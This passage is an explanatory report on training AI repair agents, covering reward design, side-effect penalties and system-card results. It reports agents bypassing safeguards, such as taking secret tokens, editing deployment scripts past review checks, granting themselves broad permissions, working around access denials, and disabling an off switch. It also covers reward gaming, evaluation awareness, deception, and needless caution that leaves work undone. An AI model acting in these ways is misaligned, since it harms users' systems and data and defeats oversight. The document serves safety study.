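Cognition, whose Devin Oncall competes with Datadog's product, doubts that specialized training is worthwhile. Rachleff and colleagues list it among techniques that "had their time in the sun" before general models improved. Devin Oncall got a perfect score on SREGym-Lite with two general models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 had scored 45.1 percent in Claude Code. Some of that rise could be due to the change of agent from Claude Code to Devin Oncall. Nobody outside the companies that develop the general models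 knows how much of the training used injected faults, so the models' success doesn't show that such training is unnecessary.

### Tidy faults and learned habits

Injected faults are usually tidier than natural ones. OpsLLM's faults came one at a time, began at a definite moment and ended within minutes. A bug injected for training has to make an existing test fail, which excludes the bugs that tests miss. *SWE-smith* says that its synthetic bugs would need a thorough study of how closely they match real issues before they could be used to evaluate agents. An agent trained only on single faults could learn to stop as soon as it finds one, a habit that agents in SREGym already had.

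More varied practice would help. Agents could train on Clark and colleagues' 90 SREGym problems, and Tian and colleagues' score for SRE-Marathon could serve as a reward for handling overlapping faults, though an agent trained on either would need a different test. Tests should be varied too. Datadog once added a feature to its agent that improved the kind of investigation the company had been testing, but other investigations got worse and no test failed.

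The reward can also reinforce the wrong behavior. An agent rewarded whenever an alert clears may learn nothing better than the restart loop that did so well on ITBench.

### Rewarding the answer or the evidence

Rewarding a correct diagnosis avoids that problem but may still reward guessing. Suppose an agent trains on thousands of versions of the 14:10 checkout failure, each with a 50% chance that the deployment is the cause. If the agent always blames the deployment, it is right half the time without checking anything.

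The agent can do better by testing the disk and the network first and blaming the deployment if both are fine. This takes 2.6 minutes on average and is right 90 percent of the time. Testing the deployment as well raises the average to 8.6 minutes and earns no more reward. The extra test only matters when the cause is not on the agent's list, and the agent can't name that cause anyway. Rewarding correct answers and penalizing time, however slightly, therefore trains the agent to skip the one check that would reveal that its list was incomplete.

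In OpsLLM's training, rewarding only the format and the final answer improved the model little, because it settled on answers that earned partial credit. The researchers then added a score of up to five points for the reasoning, with one point each for citing real evidence, respecting the connections between services, tracing a complete chain of causes, supporting the conclusion and avoiding contradictions. The model gets these points only if its diagnosis is right, so it can't earn them with a persuasive account of the wrong fault. But the judge is a small language model that reads what the trained model wrote, so it could still reward a plausible account of a lucky guess.

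*DataTrace* uses a record of what the agent opened, which is harder to fake. The benchmark plants faults in 83 data systems. In one, a company's daily revenue shows as $124 million instead of $127 million because the exchange rates are a day old. No error message appears. A well-supported diagnosis requires the agent to inspect three tables, which hold the rates, the payments and the revenue. The reward for an investigation T is

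R(T) = α · correct + β · F₁(T) − λ · cost(T)

where "correct" is 1 for the right cause and 0 otherwise, and α, β and λ are weights. F₁ combines the share of the required evidence that the agent inspected with the share of its inspections that were required. If an agent opens all three tables and one irrelevant file, F₁ is 0.86. If it opens one of the tables and one irrelevant file, then guesses correctly, F₁ is 0.40.

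After training that rewarded evidence as well as answers, the agent's accuracy rose from 29.2 to 36.7 percent, and the share of its correct diagnoses with adequate evidence rose from 83.7 to 94.6 percent. Diagnoses that were both correct and adequately supported therefore rose from about 24 to 35 percent of all cases. But this compares the agent before and after training, so it doesn't show how much rewarding answers alone would have achieved.

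*Beyond Final Answers* (2026) compared two ways of training a model to interpret images of tumor samples in a fixed series of steps. Rewarding only the final answer raised accuracy from 78.8 to 80.0 percent, but the intermediate measurements became less accurate. Rewarding the steps as well raised accuracy to 84.5 percent, with the same questions and amount of training. Reading a tumor sample is a kind of diagnosis, but experts had defined the steps in advance, which nobody can do for an unfamiliar outage.

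Evidence from mathematics and programming suggests the opposite. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, learned good strategies from rewards for final answers alone, and that models can learn to exploit rewards for individual steps. One likely reason for the difference is that it is easier to guess a diagnosis from a short list than to get a long calculation or a working program right by luck.

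Rewarding agents for evidence can also penalize thorough searches. In the exchange-rate case, an agent that opened 30 items, including all three tables, would have an F₁ of 0.18, less than half the guesser's. Yet agents find causes that nobody listed by searching broadly. *DataTrace* also accepts only one route to each answer, so an agent that found another valid route could lose credit.

Both kinds of reward require a known answer, and a reward for evidence also requires a known path to that answer. A program can often work out the path for an injected fault, but an engineer has to write it down for a real incident. Datadog's engineers did this when they recorded explanations of real alerts for AlertEval, the company's internal test of Scout.

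## Training agents to repair without doing damage

A reward for finding the right fault, or for gathering the right evidence, doesn't depend on what the agent does next. An agent could trace the checkout failure to the new release, fix it in a way that deletes every old order, and still receive the full reward. The agent's designers can't prevent this by listing everything it must not break, because that list would be as open-ended as the fault space.

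Researchers took up this problem before language models could run commands. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described a robot whose only reward is for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot has no reason to go around it. Several later proposals change the reward to penalize side effects of any kind.

### Penalties for side effects

In 2018, Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed penalizing an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. Their penalty compares how easily the agent can reach each possible state now with how easily it could have reached that state if it had done nothing, then averages the reductions. Pushing a box into a corner incurs a large penalty because the agent can't get it out again, while pushing it across an open floor incurs very little.

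The meaning of "otherwise" matters for repair. If the comparison is with the world as it was at the start, an agent at the web shop has a reason to stop customers from canceling their orders, since it can't reverse a cancellation. If the comparison is with a world in which the agent never acted, it may have a reason to undo its own work. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the robot, so a penalty on every difference from that world encourages the robot to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. They avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, so that a completed rescue becomes part of the starting point.

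Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli used the same step-by-step comparison in 2020, but measured what the agent could later achieve instead of which states it could reach. Leaving out a scaling factor, the reward becomes

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) measures how well the agent could pursue some other goal i after taking action a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The other goals can be arbitrary, and Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random.

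This penalty can punish a repair that the shop needs. Suppose there are three other goals, and Q is 1 if the agent could achieve the goal and 0 if it couldn't:

| Action while the checkout is down | Take a new order | Look up an old order | Email a customer | Penalty (before λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Roll back the release, which works | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recreate the environment, losing the orders | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
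| Delete the old orders and leave the checkout broken | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rollback gets the same penalty as pointless destruction, because both change what the agent could do by the same amount. If restoring service earns a reward of 1 and λ is above 1, the agent earns the most reward by leaving the checkout broken. A smaller λ would fix this example, but the penalty grows with the number of things a repair makes possible again, so the most valuable repairs get the largest penalties.

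Counting only losses would reduce the penalty for the rollback to zero. Turner and colleagues had a reason for counting gains too. In one of their tests, an agent penalized only for losses disables an off switch that would otherwise end the run. Counting gains would also discourage a repair agent from picking up an access token that nobody gave it, as the agent at PocketOS did. But the formula treats regaining a lost ability the same as acquiring a new one. To separate them, somebody would have to tell the agent what the system could do when it was working normally, which an agent that arrives during an outage often doesn't know.

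Nathan Grinsztajn, Johan Ferret and colleagues (2021) tried to learn from experience alone which actions are irreversible. They took random pairs of moments from an agent's past and trained a program to guess which came first. If a vase is whole in one and broken in the other, the guess is easy, which suggests that the change can't be reversed. If a robot is in the kitchen in one and the hall in the other, either could have come first. The agent can then avoid one-way changes, or a filter can block them. In simple simulated tasks, the filter eliminated side effects without using any information about the reward.

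But a good repair is also a one-way change. In the records of a well-run shop, the checkout goes from broken to working and seldom the reverse. A filter trained on those records could block rollbacks for the same reason it blocks deletions.

### Protecting other people's edits

All of this research took place in small simulated worlds. OpenAI's published account of its training describes a narrower method, which puts somebody else's work in the agent's way and rewards the agent for leaving it alone.

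OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that ordinary requests such as "clean the folder" can hide dangerous commands. It also reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt something destructive when they came across edits a user had made during the task. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make edits that conflicted with the model's, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. OpenAI also added instructions to Codex's command-line program telling the model to ask the user about such conflicts before continuing.

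An agent can earn that reward by never reverting anything, which is a bad habit for repair. After a failed fix, the agent should undo its own changes but leave everyone else's in place, so that the next attempt starts from a known state. Stratus uses a separate undo agent for this, while OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to do it itself. At the end of long runs, the model had to undo its own changes while protecting a simulated user's work that nobody had told it about.

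OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives results for four models. The first column of scores comes from the general test of destructive actions, and the other two from harder cases in which the agent has to undo its work after a long run. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Undoes its own changes perfectly | Preserves the user's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
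| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex improved on the general test but got worse on both harder measures, including the one for preserving users' work. A likely reason is that its training rewarded it for not reverting edits that appeared during a task but never required it to work out afterwards who had made which changes, and the training didn't carry over to this closely related job.

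The two later models differ mainly in how well they undo their own changes. GPT-5.4 preserved the user's work about half the time but seldom undid its own changes properly, so it must often have done the first without the second. GPT-5.5 was only slightly better at preserving the user's work but nearly three times as good at undoing its own changes. It still failed to preserve the user's work in about 40% of the hard cases. Those cases were deliberately difficult, so we can infer little about everyday use from that figure, but an outage in which engineers and an agent are changing the same settings would also be difficult.

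### Persistence and overreach

The next release partly reversed this trend. OpenAI had previously tested and deployed its models with extra instructions to be careful. For GPT-5.6, it tried to train the models to be just as careful and more independent without those instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.6 Sol also took more actions that nobody had requested than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI estimated this before release by taking records of its employees' coding sessions, keeping everything up to the last turn, and having each model write a new ending. Another model simulated the replies from files and servers, so nothing real could be damaged. A monitoring program then graded the agent's behavior from 0 to 4, where 3 means something that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without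 asking or switching off a monitoring system. Sol reached grade 3 more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

OpenAI suspects that part of the cause is Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, and has seen stronger effects when the instructions emphasize persistence. This makes repair agents harder to train, because diagnosis needs persistence. The agents in SREGym failed largely because they stopped at the first plausible anomaly. A model that has learned to push through obstacles may investigate better, but it may also treat a refused permission as an obstacle to get past.

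The reports of deleted files came within days of GPT-5.6's release in July 2026. According to Renascence, OpenAI's fix in August was a change to Codex, which now checks a deletion command's target before running it. A new version of Sol had come out two weeks earlier, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a note on the August updates, says that it was for ChatGPT and that Codex still used the July version. So OpenAI seems to have made the program around the model safer without changing the model itself. The check should catch a command that names the wrong folder by accident. It probably wouldn't have helped the user who lost work on virtual machine 6, because Sol had chosen that machine deliberately and named it correctly.

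### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes changes throughout the model's training, from the choice of data to the grading during reinforcement learning. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions wherever they occur, and teaches the model to follow a confirmation policy, written rules for when it must stop and get the user's approval.

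One test put the models to work in realistic office software with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe way to finish. The table gives the percentage of cases with each kind of unintended outcome:

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
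| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Service disruption | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Weakened security | 8.1 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 |

Without the policy, Astra did far better than Sol. But giving Sol the policy reduced destructive actions as much as training a new model did. The table also counts only harm, so an agent that did nothing would score zero on every row.

Another test began just after the agent hit a barrier, such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way around it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. Most of these situations were low-stakes, but the PocketOS incident also began with a credential problem that the agent tried to get around.

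OpenAI repeated its experiment on 54,218 tasks from employees' coding sessions. Its monitor flagged 73 of Sol's endings at grade 3, or about one in 740, and 34 of Astra's, or about one in 1,600. That difference is too large to be chance. At Astra's rate, a company whose agents completed 10,000 such turns a day would still see about six serious cases daily.

Three of OpenAI's four examples of Astra's remaining overreach come from diagnosis or repair work. When asked to investigate duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read messages as that service. When asked to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed branch, it edited the deployment script to bypass a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code. When asked to set up an hourly helper to fix failing tests, it gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for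 individual actions. OpenAI chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often each kind of work goes wrong, but they do fit the pattern of an agent encountering a restriction while trying to solve a legitimate problem. Flags for searching for credentials became more frequent, which was the exception to the general improvement.

Part of the improvement might be due to Astra recognizing tests. In 9.6 percent of the simulated sessions, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an evaluation, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded all cases where either model mentioned this, Astra still had 57 percent fewer grade 3 flags. That is reassuring for this experiment, although a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found such remarks in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning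 setting and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way.

Longer assignments remain a weakness. In late September OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and move from one task to the next. OpenAI tested whether they keep the permissions for each task separate when the limits change without notice. A monitor flagged moderate overstepping, such as carrying information from one job into an unrelated one, in 8.6 percent of samples when five other tasks came between the first and the last, and in 19.7 percent when ten did. None of the cases was severe. An agent on call for a web shop would have completed hundreds of such tasks, and an approval given during one outage would no longer apply in the next.

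Progress has not been steady since then either. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It also cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

Anthropic's models have a similar problem. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes two tests of destructive behavior, one in a simulated backend and one with replayed coding sessions. Anthropic rates the overall behavior of a later model, Claude Mythos 5, as slightly worse than Mythos Preview's but better than that of most earlier Claude models. It reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve what the user wants. Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicates that the model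 represents these actions as transgressive while taking them. If so, explaining the rules more clearly would do little to prevent them, because the model acts this way despite already having the relevant knowledge.

### Scoring harm and inaction together

An agent can avoid nearly all of these failures by refusing any risky command or asking about every step, but then the checkout stays broken. One coding agent showed a mild form of this effect, leaving more tasks unfinished when it had to follow Do and colleagues' written rules about being careful.

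OpenAI now treats needless caution as a fault as well. One of its tests for monitoring programs involves an agent that asks for permission when the task is clear and no rule requires approval, which OpenAI classes as avoiding the task. Asking for permission also helps only if the agent waits for a real answer. In simulated cybersecurity challenges, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra often tried to get permission for certain actions (81 percent), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 percent).

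A test that measures only avoidance can't distinguish a careful agent from an idle one. The GPT-5.6 card therefore adds a combined score, which counts a run only if the agent completed the task correctly and overwrote nothing. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.44. If the scores are shares of runs, subtracting one from the other shows what happened in the rest:

| Model | Correct, nothing overwritten (%) | Nothing overwritten, but task not done correctly (%) | Something overwritten (%) |
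|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 44 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 39 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 37 | 44 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 32 | 41 | 27 |

Sol and GPT-5.5 tie on the combined score, although Sol did damage in 17 percent of runs and GPT-5.5 in 12 percent. The score treats a run that changed nothing as equally bad as a run that wiped out a user's work.

Giving each outcome a penalty would separate the two models. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an unfinished task and k for an overwrite, whether or not the agent also finished the task. GPT-5.5's average penalty is then 0.44 + 0.12k, and Sol's is 0.39 + 0.17k, so GPT-5.5 is the better choice whenever an overwrite is worse than an unfinished task, as it usually is. An agent that does nothing always gets a penalty of 1, so GPT-5.5 is worth using only if k is below about 4.7, and Sol only if k is below about 3.6. These limits are lower than they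 would be in ordinary work, because OpenAI deliberately planted the data that the models overwrote. The value of k depends on how easily people can recover from an overwrite. It might be well below 1 if there is a good backup, but it would be far above both limits if the agent overwrote the only copy of the shop's orders.

Showing that an agent rarely causes disasters takes many test runs. An agent that causes no damage in 300 independent runs could still have a damage rate of 1 percent, since an agent with that rate would complete 300 runs without damage about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In the earlier web shop example, a risk of only 0.12 percent was enough to make deleting the environment the wrong choice. Ruling out that rate with the same confidence would take about 2,500 runs without damage.

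A test could also use pairs of outages to catch agents that always recreate the environment or always refuse to. In each pair, the alert and the broken checkout would look the same, and only recreating the environment would restore service. In one outage, a tested backup holds the orders, and in the other, the environment holds the only copy. The agent would pass only if it recreated the first environment and left the second alone. To pass reliably, it would have to look for a backup and check that it works. Adding a simulated engineer who takes twenty minutes to reply, and deducting points for each minute of the outage, would test whether the agent can judge when asking justifies the delay.

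OpenAI already measures both kinds of error in the separate model that reviews risky commands from its dots. It edited records of employees' dots so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by removing the user's permission, and measured how many of those actions the reviewer blocked. It also replayed 5,000 unedited requests and measured how many the reviewer blocked. The second test is needed because a reviewer that blocked everything would score perfectly on the first.
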